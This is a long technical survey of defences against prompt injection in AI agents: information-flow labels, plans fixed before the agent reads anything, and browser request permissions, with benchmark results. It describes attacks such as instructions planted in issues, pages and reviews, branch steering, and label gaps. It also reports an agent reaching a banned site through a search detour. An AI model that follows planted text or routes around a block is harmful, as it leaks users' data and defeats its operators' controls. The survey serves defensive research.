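{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

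If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, a summary of both may go only to B and C. A could learn something from it about the second document, and D could learn something about the first.

Two basic policies use these labels. Under the first, an agent may take a consequential action, such as paying someone or deleting a file, only if it made the decision in a trusted context. Under the second, data may go only to people who are allowed to read it. For tools that only send data out, designers often accept a call that satisfies either policy, reasoning that if nothing untrusted has influenced the agent, the user probably wanted the disclosure.

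Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a June 2026 article for developers, gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but not yet allowed to see them. Once the agent has read both emails, the allowed readers of anything it writes are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it may not send Marco a reply on its own. If Priya had copied Marco in, the allowed readers would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could send the reply.

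The example depends on enforcing the second policy by itself. If satisfying either policy were enough and the system treated colleagues' emails as trusted, the agent could send Marco the sales figures. The label would also block a reply to Marco that didn't mention sales.

The same article applies labels to a known attack on coding agents, in which a stranger uses an issue in a public repository to request information from a private one. The agent's context becomes both untrusted and private, so the policy forbids the agent from posting publicly. Microsoft worked with GitHub to add labels to GitHub's tool server. By default, content from public repositories is labeled public and untrusted, and content from private repositories is labeled private and trusted. Support for the labels in GitHub's command-line agent is experimental and covers only some tools.

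### How one page blocks everything after it

A plain agent under these policies has one label ℓ for its whole context. The label starts as trusted and public. When a tool returns a result with label r, the software replaces ℓ with ℓ ⊔ r. Every call the model then proposes inherits ℓ, because no method can precisely trace which parts of the context influenced a language model's output.

Suppose a user asks an agent to check the weather on a public website and then pay 800 euros in rent to an account number given in the request.

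1. The request is trusted, so ℓ is trusted.
2. The agent opens the weather page, which is untrusted. Now ℓ = trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted.
3. The model proposes the payment exactly as the user specified it. The call inherits the label "untrusted", and the first policy blocks it.

The weather page contained no attack and was unrelated to the rent. If the agent had paid first and checked the weather afterwards, the policy would have allowed both steps. A join never turns an untrusted label back into a trusted one, so the policy also blocks every later payment, deletion or booking in the session.

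Conventional programs can avoid some of this. Denning describes Fenton's machine, which raises a program's label when the program enters a branch that depends on a secret and restores the old label when the branch ends. An agent can't restore its old label this way, because the weather page stays in the text the model reads at every later step. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) borrows the same kind of rising label from an existing programming library and lets a helper model keep calling tools after reading untrusted data, as long as the label permits each call.

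Almost any useful step a browser agent takes might be consequential. In tests on WASP, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, 2026) applied the first policy to clicking, typing, pressing keys and opening web addresses. A tainted agent could still scroll, hover, open and close tabs, and stop.

Costa and colleagues measured how the policies affected task completion on AgentDojo with no attacks present. A plain agent running on GPT-4o completed 93.3% of the Slack tasks without the policies and 20.0% with them. On the banking tasks, its completion rate fell from 98.8% to 37.5%.

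### How FIDES keeps the planner clean

FIDES, the system Costa and colleagues built, limits tainting by hiding untrusted results from the planner, the model that chooses the actions. When a tool returns a result, the software compares the label of each part with ℓ. If showing a part to the planner would change ℓ, the software stores it in a variable and shows only the variable's name. The planner can then do three things with the variable:

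- It can pass the variable to another tool, and the software fills in the contents when it makes the call. To forward three emails to a colleague, the planner never needs to read them.
- It can ask a quarantined model, which has no tools, a question about the contents. The answer goes into a new variable with the same restrictions. This is enough to send someone a summary of the emails.
- It can open the variable and read the contents, at the price of tainting its own context.

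The third option distinguishes FIDES from designs that fix the whole plan before the agent reads anything. An agent needs this option when its next step depends on the content of the data, for example when it should create a calendar event only if one of the emails contains a meeting request.

Costa and colleagues propose a compromise for such cases. The quarantined model may answer only yes or no, and the label records this restriction. A policy can then allow consequential actions even after the planner has read the answer, because one bit cannot carry an attacker's instructions.

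Even a one-bit answer can be wrong. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* describes a defence called UCM, which hides untrusted parts of a web page and lets a quarantined model return only restricted answers, such as a number or a choice from a list. These answers do not taint the planner. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested UCM with five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. None of the attacks that planted instructions succeeded, but attacks that planted false data the user's task relied on succeeded in 43.3 to 63.3% of attempts, depending on the model. There were only six such scenarios, so the exact rates mean little, but they do show that a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted source is still untrusted when something important depends on it.

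The policies that Costa and colleagues used on AgentDojo have a similar gap. For payments, the software checked that the planner's context was trusted when it decided to pay, but ignored the labels of the values passed to the payment tool. An agent could send money to an account number taken from a stranger's file, as long as the number stayed in a variable. A stricter policy that also required trusted values would stop the agent from paying any bill whose details came from an untrusted file.

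For secrecy, the proven guarantee is explicit secrecy, which counts only direct copying as a leak. An attacker who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still infer something about private data. Costa and colleagues accept this because, like Dongol, they consider noninterference too strict for useful agents.

### Results by kind of task

Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's user tasks by what the planner needs to see. Their shares for each environment work out to 26 tasks that only move data between tools, 51 that also need the quarantined model and 20 that are data-dependent. They use "data-dependent" more narrowly than the AutoDojo study's three-way split of requests would suggest. For example, paying a bill does not count as data-dependent if the amount can pass from the file to the payment inside a variable.

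The table shows the share of tasks completed with OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model that has since been replaced. No attack was present in these tests, and no one could approve blocked actions.

| Environment | Data-dependent share of tasks | No defence | Plain agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 5.0% | 70.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
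| Banking | 43.8% | 96.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 42.9% | 87.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |

In banking and Slack, FIDES completed about as many tasks as there are data-independent ones, so most of the loss probably comes from the policies themselves. Many of the blocked banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. In workspace, where nearly every task is data-independent, FIDES came close to the undefended agent. The plain agent did better than FIDES only in travel, where many tools are allowed in an untrusted context if no private data leaks, so hiding data is a handicap.

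Results also depend on the planner's skill. With GPT-4o, FIDES completed only 41.0% of travel tasks, partly because the model mixed up variable names. In one Slack task, it fetched a list of channels it did not need, which tainted its context. Occasionally it was lucky. When asked to change a password if a transaction looked suspicious, it judged by the amount alone without opening the untrusted description, so the policy allowed the change.

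Kolluri and colleagues say defences of this type can reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. With GPT-5, they found a smaller gap. FIDES completed 57.1% of tasks without human approval, compared with 72.3% for an undefended agent whose actions a person always approved. Telling the planner about the labels and policies, as their system PRUDENTIA does, raised the FIDES figure to 72.7%. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from poor planning around the policies, at least on a benchmark with few data-dependent tasks.

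In the attack test with GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against the plain agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy check off, and none with the check on. Their count leaves out some cases that AgentDojo scores as successes, such as an injection that only makes the agent recommend a place to the user. More importantly, they labelled as untrusted every field that any of the benchmark's attacks uses. Labels chosen this way cannot miss any of those attacks, so the zero does not measure how well anyone would label real data.

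Zverev and colleagues built SPIDES, which brings the same design to the browser. They tested it on 28 linked websites they had made and labelled themselves, with 41 data-independent and 15 data-dependent tasks. In the attack tests, they assumed that an attacker whose instructions reached a model could dictate its next actions. No attack succeeded. In the tests without attacks, a simulated user approved every blocked action.

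| Model | Data-independent tasks, no defence | Data-independent tasks, SPIDES | Data-dependent tasks, no defence | Data-dependent tasks, SPIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.3% | 81.5% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 83.9% | 69.8% | 100.0% | 97.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52.7% | 58.0% | 73.3% | 92.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 93.3% | 94.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.9% | 77.1% | 100.0% | 96.0% |

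The agent can still complete data-dependent tasks because someone approves them. SPIDES asked for an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task. Opus 5.5 did better with SPIDES than without it because the provider's safety filters blocked the undefended agent when it read attachments with passwords or phishing messages, and SPIDES hid some of these from the planner. Depending on the model, a run cost $0.37 to $1.42 with SPIDES and $0.17 to $0.66 without it.

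### Who labels a web page

An email comes with a list of recipients and a sender, whom the mail server may be able to authenticate. A web page comes with little more than its origin, the combination of protocol, host and port that browsers use to tell sites apart. Zverev and colleagues explain that the origin is not enough because a single shop page can contain the shop's own text, a stranger's review and the user's saved card. If the software trusts the whole origin, a review can trigger a purchase, but if it distrusts the origin, the user has to approve every consequential step.

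In their solution, the user keeps a list of origins whose operators they trust, and has accounts only on those. The operators label the elements of their pages, marking reviews as untrusted and the card as readable only by the user and the shop. Everything on any other site counts as untrusted and public. The agent can click on a listed site only in a trusted context, since the click might use the user's account. Clicks elsewhere are less restricted, because at worst they send data out.

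No such labels are in general use, so researchers have had to write their own. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* reports that 15 to 30 rules per site were enough for GitLab, Reddit and Booking.com. It also notes that 3,000 domains account for half of internet traffic, which makes labelling the most popular sites look feasible. *Secure-CUA* (2026), another defence that hides untrusted regions, has a rule file with 24 entries for a shop and 66 for GitLab.

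The two projects also disagree about whether to trust product listings. UCM counts official listings as trusted, whereas Secure-CUA marks product names and descriptions as untrusted, even where they reappear in a cart or an order confirmation. Both choices are reasonable, because a site can vouch for listings it writes itself but not for those written by sellers on a marketplace open to anyone.

*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) gives a more precise test, which counts a region as user-generated if anyone other than the site's operator can make it display something different. A post's timestamp is therefore user-generated, because the post's author chose when to post, but the word "created" before it is not.

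Even careful labelling can miss untrusted text. For their WASP tests, Kolluri and colleagues marked buttons and other site controls as trusted and hid the posts. Their printed example of a labelled page hides an attacker-written post title in the body of the page, but the title is still visible in the name of the browser tab and in the addresses of links marked as trusted.

A model can also do the labelling, though it must not read the attacker's text while doing so. For UCM, Claude Sonnet 4.5 received pages with all the text removed and inferred from the remaining structure which parts strangers could write. It found every untrusted group of elements on Reddit but missed about 7% on Booking.com and about 10% on GitLab, and it hid some trusted content on all three sites. *Prismata* (2026) also infers labels, and tries to settle each one before any attacker's text is in view. According to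 the paper, this is impossible for some page layouts, but they are rare. In those layouts, an attacker can influence the labels only of elements whose path from the top of the page runs through the planted text.

### What follows from a wrong label

If the software mistakenly hides a harmless button, the agent may fail at its task. But if it shows a stranger's text as trusted, the planner can read that text without becoming tainted, so the proof no longer applies.

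One experiment with UCM measured the effect of the second kind of mistake by deliberately labelling a single element as trusted, the issue description in which WASP plants its attacks. The attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 0% to 6%, compared with 17% for an undefended agent and 8% for one with a written warning. The margins of error were 5 to 8 percentage points, so the test does not show that UCM with one wrong label was better than the warning. The attacks were developed against the undefended agent, and one aimed at the mislabelled element might succeed more often.

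The default label therefore matters. In SPIDES, an element on a trusted site counts as trusted and public unless the operator has labelled it or something that contains it. If an operator adds a comment box and forgets to label it, strangers can write directly to the planner. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* instead starts with everything hidden and reveals what it can establish as trusted, so forgetting something only reduces functionality. For a site that changes every week, hiding by default seems the better choice, even if the agent sometimes cannot see a button.

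Zverev and colleagues describe the wider effects of mistakes in the user's list of trusted sites. If the user leaves out their bank, SPIDES treats their account data as public and does not count a transfer as consequential. If they add a dishonest site, its operator can label an attack as trusted. Correct labels can also be too coarse. SPIDES records readers as whole sites, so it cannot always tell a private message from a public comment on the same site and may allow a leak from one to the other.

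## Plans fixed before the agent reads anything

A mislabelled comment is dangerous because the planner reads it while it is still choosing actions. If the planner finishes its plan before any page loads, text on a page cannot add an action, however that text is labelled. But the planner then has to choose every action before the agent has seen what the pages contain.

### Two models and a controller

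*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) introduced the split between a planner and a quarantined model. Only the planner can use tools, because the design assumes that an attacker may take over the quarantined model at any moment. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes data between them.

Willison's planner, like the one in FIDES, sees only the names of the variables that hold untrusted text. Unlike the FIDES planner, it can't read their contents, so it can have an email summarised for the user without seeing the email or the summary. Willison makes one exception, which lets the planner see answers the controller can check, such as a choice from a fixed set of categories.

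Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and the protection fails if a single programming mistake lets untrusted text reach the planner. The text can still trick the user, for example into copying private data to an attacker's site.

### CaMeL's programs

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, has the planner write the whole task as a program before anything runs. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its design and give an example much like this one:

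```
posts = read_channel("general")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's email address", posts)
send_message(address, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

An interpreter runs the program, which is written in a restricted form of Python, and calls the tools and the quarantined model. The planner wrote all three lines before the software read the channel, so an instruction planted in the channel cannot add a fourth line. This property, called control-flow integrity, means that the plan alone determines which tools can run, in what order and under what conditions.

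Control-flow integrity does not protect the values in the plan. Anyone who can post in the channel can give a false address for Bob, and the third line will send the message to a stranger. CaMeL therefore gives every value a capability, which records its source and permitted readers, much like a FIDES label. Before each tool call, policies written as Python functions check the arguments' capabilities and allow or deny the call. People still have to write the policies, which takes expertise, and there is no automatic way to derive them.

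Software can examine a complete plan before it runs. CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, translates the plan into a finite set of states, and a model checker then examines every possible path through them. If a rule allows messages only to trusted recipients, the plan above fails before any tool is called, because the address comes from the quarantined model. The checker returns the path that breaks the rule, and the planner can try to repair the plan. To keep the number of states finite, CaMeLoT assumes that any loop might stop or continue after each pass, so it sometimes rejects safe plans.

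For action-open requests, such as "do what this email asks", the planner cannot make a plan in advance because it is not allowed to read the email that contains the steps. CaMeL also fails on AgentDyn, where agents have to change their plans partway through a task.

### The case against general-purpose agents

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, argue that designers should choose to accept this loss. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while both agents and defences depend on the current kind of language model. They therefore recommend building agents that cannot solve arbitrary tasks. Once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

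"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" describes six designs that follow this principle to different degrees. The strictest is a customer-service bot that picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. Another design gives each document to a separate model instance, which can return only a restricted answer, such as whether the document is an invoice. A malicious file can still be misclassified as an invoice, but it cannot affect how the agent handles the other files.

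A looser design fixes the list of tool calls in advance. If a user asks the agent to send today's schedule to a named recipient, the plan is to read the calendar and then email that person. Text planted in a calendar entry can change the body of the email but not the recipient. CaMeL generalizes this design by replacing the list with a full program.

In a blog post that shares the paper's title, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) calls the trade-off unpopular but says it makes the paper more credible, since nobody has a general solution. Willison also doubts one of the paper's examples, a coding agent that sees outside documentation only as strictly formatted function descriptions, because even a 30-character function name might be enough to cause harm.

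The best models have become much harder to hijack since mid-2025. This weakens the argument for restricted agents when a low failure rate is acceptable, but the argument still holds when someone needs a guarantee.

### Planning for an unseen screen

CaMeL-NOVA (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. A tool such as "send email" has a fixed meaning, but a click at given coordinates might log in, delete data or open an advertisement, depending on what is on the screen. The planner cannot see the screen, so it has to write a branch for each situation it can foresee.

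1. The planner receives the user's request, a list of functions and general advice on operating a computer. It writes the entire program, and it never sees the screen, even later.
2. The program observes. It asks a quarantined vision model to describe the screenshot, or collects text from the page's underlying structure.
3. The program verifies. A second quarantined call compares this description with a condition the planner predicted, such as "a cookie banner is visible", and returns a short verdict.
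4. The interpreter uses the verdict to select one of the branches the planner has already written.
5. The program acts. It asks the vision model where a certain button or field is, clicks or types there, and checks whether the screen changed. If nothing happened, it tries another description or a fallback.

One OSWorld task is "Browse the natural products database." The request does not specify what is on the screen, so GPT-5's plan has separate branches for an open website, the desktop and an empty search page. On a website, the plan first tries the site's search box and searches the wider web only if the results look irrelevant. The task starts on a site about medicines, where the right link is two levels down in a list of categories. Planners left the site too quickly for other natural-products databases from their training data, so Foerster and colleagues instructed them to explore the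 open site first. They also added other common routines, such as dismissing cookie notices and recovering from failed clicks, to the planner's standing instructions.

The resulting plans are far larger than those CaMeL needs for AgentDojo's simulated tools. The middle column below shows CaMeL on OSWorld with generic instructions and no verification function.

| Average per plan | CaMeL on AgentDojo | CaMeL on OSWorld | CaMeL-NOVA on OSWorld |
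|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |

About half of a CaMeL-NOVA plan consists of fallbacks that go unused in a given run. On AgentDojo, 79.4% of branches depend only on the plan's own values, such as loop counters, whereas in CaMeL-NOVA, 90.6% depend on what the agent observes or whether an action worked. This lets the agent cope with surprises, but it also gives a hostile page many more chances to influence which path the agent takes.

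### How much usefulness remains

OSWorld tests agents on realistic tasks in applications such as Chrome, LibreOffice and GIMP. Of its 369 tasks, 339 can be scored automatically. Foerster and colleagues first ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 with no defence and a limit of 15 steps, and it solved 109 of them. (Its published success rate, with 50 steps, is considerably higher.) They then ran CaMeL-NOVA on the same 109 tasks, with Claude as the vision model.

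| Attempts allowed per task | Tasks solved, of 109 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 31 (28.4%) |
| 2 | 46 (42.2%) |
| 3 | 57 (52.3%) |
| 4 | 61 (56.0%) |
| 5 | 62 (56.9%) |

The paper's headline claim that the design retains up to 57% of the performance of frontier models comes from the last row. The undefended agent had only one attempt, so the comparable figure is 28.4%. That may slightly understate how much performance the design retains, because the 109 tasks are the ones the undefended agent happened to solve in a single run, and it might fail some of them on a second run.

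The same issue affects the reported improvement of up to 19% for small open models. With UI-TARS-1.5-7B as the vision model, CaMeL-NOVA solved 77 of the 339 tasks within three attempts, while undefended UI-TARS solved 60 in one attempt. When CaMeL-NOVA also had only one attempt, it solved 51, although it had a separate model for planning.

Counting the best of five attempts assumes that something can recognise the successful one and that the failures do no harm. A benchmark can restore the machine before each attempt, but the effects of failed attempts on a real mailbox remain.

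A single run may capture some of the benefit of repeated attempts. Because the planner doesn't use information from earlier failures, it can write several plans in parallel and merge them. Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, combined five plans into a single branching program. On its first attempt, the merged program solved 27 of 55 tasks that separate plans had solved only on the second to fifth attempt.

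The planner's skill matters more than the vision model's. On the 60 tasks that undefended UI-TARS had solved, CaMeL-NOVA solved 39 to 41 within five attempts with each of three very different vision models. On a smaller set of 17 tasks, GPT-5 solved 12 as the planner and Grok-4 solved 10, while seven other planners solved between four and six. The instructions mattered too. On the 60 tasks, the generic version solved 11 within three attempts and CaMeL-NOVA solved 35.

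CaMeL-NOVA used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. A FIDES variant used 29.6 times as many, because it calls the planner again at every step with the full history. Within five attempts, the FIDES variant solved 40 of the 60 tasks and CaMeL-NOVA solved 39. In the cost test on 17 tasks, the hosted models cost $5.40 with CaMeL-NOVA and $76.07 with the FIDES variant.

### Steering the agent between planned branches

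A page cannot add a branch to the plan, but it can influence which branch the agent takes and where the agent clicks. In an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering, a deceptive page leads the vision model to report a false condition or the wrong location. The interpreter then carries out a step the planner wrote for a different situation. For example, a planned click to dismiss a notice might take the agent to the attacker's site.

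The damage this can do depends on the plan. An attacker may need to falsify the result of only one lookup to send the agent to another site. Stealing money requires a user whose task already includes a transfer, an agent that is logged in at the right moment, and at least two false readings that agree. The agent still cannot take an action outside the plan.

CaMeL's policies were meant to protect values, but Foerster and colleagues left them out because a policy cannot evaluate a click unless the click's effect is known. They tried two heuristic checks instead. In the first, another model compares the vision model's answer with the page's underlying structure. In the second, an independent model also examines the screenshot.

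Neither check was reliable. The first check flagged the attack in six of ten runs when the advertisement imitated a routine part of the page. The second flagged a more elaborate version in five of ten. An advertisement with deliberately altered pixels evaded both. On 17 harmless tasks, the first check raised four false alarms and the second raised three, usually because it mistook a real cookie notice for a fake. The samples are small, but the checks were already tuned to this one type of attack. Foerster and colleagues found that broader coverage would block more legitimate work. The second check also raised token use to 6.57 times that of the undefended agent.

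Zingrillo and colleagues then built a benchmark for branch steering, with 101 tasks ranging from bank transfers to warehouse logistics. On the 74 attack configurations that both systems could run, attacks succeeded 67 times against an ordinary agent and 65 times against CaMeL-NOVA. A fixed plan by itself gives almost no protection against attacks of this kind.

Their defence, COBRA, adds limits to each branch. After the planner has written the program, another trusted model call specifies which sites and tools each branch may use and which values it may send. When the interpreter enters a branch, software between the agent and the network checks every web request and tool call against that branch's limits. It checks requests because they show what a click is about to do, which can't be determined from the click alone. The limits change with each branch, so permissions from an earlier step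 do not carry over to a later one.

None of the 199 attack cases in the benchmark succeeded against the full COBRA system. When Zingrillo and colleagues switched off the protection each case was designed to test, 174 succeeded. COBRA wrongly blocked four of 138 harmless runs.

This result depends on a model writing the right limits. In a separate check of 30 cases against hand-written expectations, the limits were correct in 28, too strict in one and too loose in one. COBRA also can't check a value that never appears in a request. If a checkout request lists only the items, the agent has to read the total from the screen, where an attacker's text may imitate the site's price. Without an approved description of a site's operations, COBRA can only limit which sites the agent contacts. In a test on WASP without such descriptions, all 14 attacks that stayed on the permitted site succeeded.

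The COBRA study also gives a newer and fairer measure of usefulness, because the defended and undefended agents each had up to five attempts. Of 361 tasks in an extended version of OSWorld, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 184 (51.0%) without a defence and 140 (38.8%) as both planner and vision model in COBRA. Solved tasks fell from 35 to 14 in LibreOffice's spreadsheet program but rose from 14 to 18 in the code editor VS Code.

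### Website functions instead of clicks

Some of these difficulties come from planning in terms of clicks. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm*, argue that web agents should instead write programs from documented website functions, such as one that adds a product to the cart. They would use agents that read the page before choosing each step only for tasks that need them. They judged that every task in WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, could run as a fixed program, and that for 81% of the tasks the program would not need to call a language model. This analysis assumes that every site offers a complete and trustworthy set of functions, which most sites do not.

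Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built such an agent, called Baya, in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, and had to write the functions by hand. On the benchmark's forum, the site's 16 existing functions were enough for only 33% of the tasks. For features available only through the pages, such as voting, they wrote scripts that operate the browser.

A coding model with no access to the live site writes a program from these functions and tests it on simulated responses. A separate process then runs the program. If it fails, the coding model receives an error message and may revise the program up to three times. An error message could carry an injection to the coding model, for example by quoting a product review, so Baya passes on only diagnostics that the trusted functions generate.

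| | Utility on 581 WebArena tasks | Attack success rate on WASP | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baya | 77.8% | 0% | 327 seconds |
| Step-by-step agent with the same functions and a browser | 66.7% | 16.2% | 87 seconds |
| Step-by-step agent with a browser only | 55.1% | 25.5% | 60 seconds |

In this test, the fixed plan made the agent safer and more useful, but much slower. The choice of tasks favours it, however, because the analysis of WebArena found no tasks whose steps come from the page, and Chow and colleagues say that Baya cannot support such tasks. They also exclude attacks that change the outcome within the plan, for example by getting the agent to buy a counterfeit instead of the product the user wanted. Someone has to build and maintain the functions for every site. An agent could explore a site and write them, but text planted on that site might then influence functions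 that Baya treats as trusted.

### When the planner is a small model

The quality of a plan depends on the model that writes it, and many people run small models on their own machines. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested several defences on AgentDojo with 15 open models, 13 of which had between 1.7 and 12 billion parameters. Each model had to write its own plans and policies.

With eight of the 15 models, CaMeL's planner failed to produce a program that ran in more than 15% of episodes. Granite-4.2-8B had the highest failure rate, 68%, because it returned no code. These failures reduced utility but rarely weakened security, since a program that doesn't run can do no harm. In three other defences, Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT, the agent's model writes the policy that defines what the agent is allowed to do, and mistakes in that policy let attacks through.

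| Defence | Successful attacks, of 13,935 | Utility without attacks | Utility under attack | Tokens per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,322 | 59.4% | 50.2% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 676 | 43.8% | 40.6% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 435 | 40.1% | 35.7% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 214 | 35.7% | 34.9% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 20 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0 | 28.1% | 29.0% | 17,100 |

CapLite, which Xu and colleagues designed, does not let the model write any part of the policy. Code sorts the tools into those that read and those that change something, using the verbs in their names and descriptions. The planner commits to a list of changes before the agent reads anything, though the agent can still choose what to look up as it goes. Before each change, code checks that the recipient, amount, object or destination exactly matches a value in the user's request, so a request that mentions 100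 euros does not authorise a payment of 1 euro. If the request lacks a value, CapLite asks the user. Nobody answered in these tests, so these cases counted as failures.

The zero follows from this rule, but it covers only attacks that need a tool call. CapLite doesn't stop planted text from adding a sentence to the agent's final answer, and it doesn't control the wording of messages the agent sends.

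Utility under attack was 29.0% with CapLite and 50.2% without a defence. Xu and colleagues attribute most of this gap to small models' poor planning. In 42.8% of the failures without an attack, the committed changes were wrong or missing, while unanswered questions to the user were the main cause in only 8.0%. But more capable models did not close the gap. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one of the two larger models tested, had a utility under attack of 46.2% with CapLite and 77.9% without a defence. The design may also contribute to the gap, because an agent with a fixed list of changes cannot repeat or vary steps according to what it finds.

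Xu and colleagues also tested looser rules on eight of the models. Removing the final check raised utility in the absence of attacks from 25.6% to 31.2%, and 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded. Keeping the check but letting the planner add changes after reading tool results raised utility to 27.7%, and 53 attacks succeeded.

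## Permissions enforced inside the browser

CapLite can compare a payment's amount with the user's request because its agents call tools that have names and arguments. A browser agent clicks, types and scrolls instead, and a click may open an email or delete it. People think of rules like "don't delete my email", but a rule about clicks can only refer to positions on a screen. Security researchers call this mismatch the semantic gap.

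Going to a web address is a browser action with a clearer meaning, but an agent can easily get around a ban on it. *ceLLMate* discusses a published attack on OpenAI's Operator, in which text in a GitHub issue led the agent to open the user's Hacker News account and collect a private email address. When ceLLMate's developers barred an agent from navigating to Hacker News, the agent searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result. A list of forbidden actions would have to cover every such route.

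### From clicks to web requests

However an agent makes a purchase or deletes something, the browser normally has to send a request to the site's server. ceLLMate is a Chrome extension that, like COBRA, checks these requests because their meaning is clearer than a click's. For example, submitting data to one particular GitLab address always adds an SSH key, which gives its holder access to the user's code.

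1. The site publishes an agent sitemap, a file that lists the security-relevant requests and names the action each one performs.
2. The site or a trusted third party writes a set of permissions for those actions. Each permission allows an action, denies it or allows it under a condition.
3. When the user sets a task, a language model predicts which sites the agent needs and selects the smallest sufficient set of permissions for each. The model reads only the user's request and the descriptions of the permissions, so text planted on a page cannot influence the selection.
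4. The user reviews the selection in a dialog, corrects it if necessary and confirms it. It then stays fixed until the user changes it.
5. The extension compares every request from the agent's browser session with the confirmed permissions and lets it through or blocks it. It also blocks requests to unrelated sites, so the detour through DuckDuckGo fails.

The extension does not use what the screen shows to decide whether to allow an action, so branch steering cannot make it allow a forbidden request. A deceptive page can still lead the agent to make a permitted request.

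### A purchase under 50 dollars

Suppose the user asks the agent to look at their Amazon cart and check out if the total is under 50 dollars. The relevant part of the sitemap, with the permissions this task needs, looks like this:

| Request to Amazon | Action | Permission for this task |
|---|---|---|
| Load the cart page | ViewCart | Allowed |
| Submit a change to the cart | UpdateCart | Not selected, so blocked |
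| Submit the order | PlaceOrder | Allowed if total ≤ 50 |

The total does not appear in the order request. The sitemap therefore specifies where it appears on the checkout page, and the extension reads it there and stores it, because that page has gone by the time the browser sends the order. A short function then compares the stored total with the limit the model took from the user's request. (A cart of exactly 50 dollars passes, although the user said "under".)

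If the agent changes a quantity and immediately checks out, the function might use the old total. The developers' interim solution is a small program that slows down rapid actions, but a complete solution needs the site's help. Amazon, for example, disables its checkout button until the new total appears. The limit also applies to each order separately, so an agent could buy two carts at 49 dollars each. To prevent this, the policy can count orders and allow only one.

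Even then, the rule covers the price but not the choice of product. If the user asks for a well-reviewed kettle and a planted review leads the agent to a different one for 49 dollars, the order goes through. Unlike FIDES, which uses labels for this purpose, ceLLMate does not track whether untrusted text caused a request.

### Tests of ceLLMate

The security test used WASP's two GitLab tasks, commenting on an issue and upvoting one. For both, the model correctly selected permission to read and write issues. The developers then ran their 12 attack scripts, one for each of WASP's attacker goals on GitLab. The extension blocked all 12, including attempts to delete a project and to create access tokens.

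All of these goals required an action outside the permissions, so the test shows that the extension enforces its rules. It gives little evidence about how many real attacks would need a forbidden action. The developers left out WASP's Reddit attacks, which mostly use comments, a permitted action, for phishing or harassment. They also did not measure how many tasks an agent can complete under the policies.

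To measure the delay, they ran a script of 11 page navigations on GitLab 30 times. The script took 13.93 seconds without the extension, 14.94 seconds with a sitemap of 100 entries (7.25% longer) and 16.02 seconds with 300 entries (15% longer). The extension therefore added at most a fifth of a second per page, far less than a model usually takes to choose an action.

For the selection test, the developers adapted 209 shopping, travel and coding tasks from an existing benchmark, and two researchers labelled the smallest set of permissions each task needed. A selection counted as correct only if it matched that set.

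| Model | Correct permissions, 209 tasks | Correct permissions and values, 32 shopping tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.2% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.6% | 81.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.0% | 96.9% |

Every model was more than 94% accurate in each of the three categories. Two models got about one in six tasks wrong in the right-hand column, which covers tasks where the model also had to fill in values such as a price limit or a quantity. Newer models would probably do better, but the developers had rewritten the tasks to name the site and state realistic constraints, and people's requests are often vaguer.

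### What a wrong selection does to the guarantee

ceLLMate guarantees that no request the confirmed permissions forbid leaves the agent's browser session, provided the sitemap is correct and no other extension interferes. A wrong selection does not break this guarantee, but the extension then enforces the wrong policy. If the model selects too little, the task fails. If it selects too much, an attacker who takes over the agent can use the extra permission.

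Some errors both block the user's task and allow actions the task doesn't need. When a user wanted to add a sofa costing less than 300 dollars to a wish list, one model chose permission to add items to the shopping cart up to a price limit. The agent could not have added the sofa to the wish list, but it could have put items in the cart. The paper describes both overly strict and overly permissive errors but does not count them, so the accuracy figures do not show how often a mistake would help an attacker.

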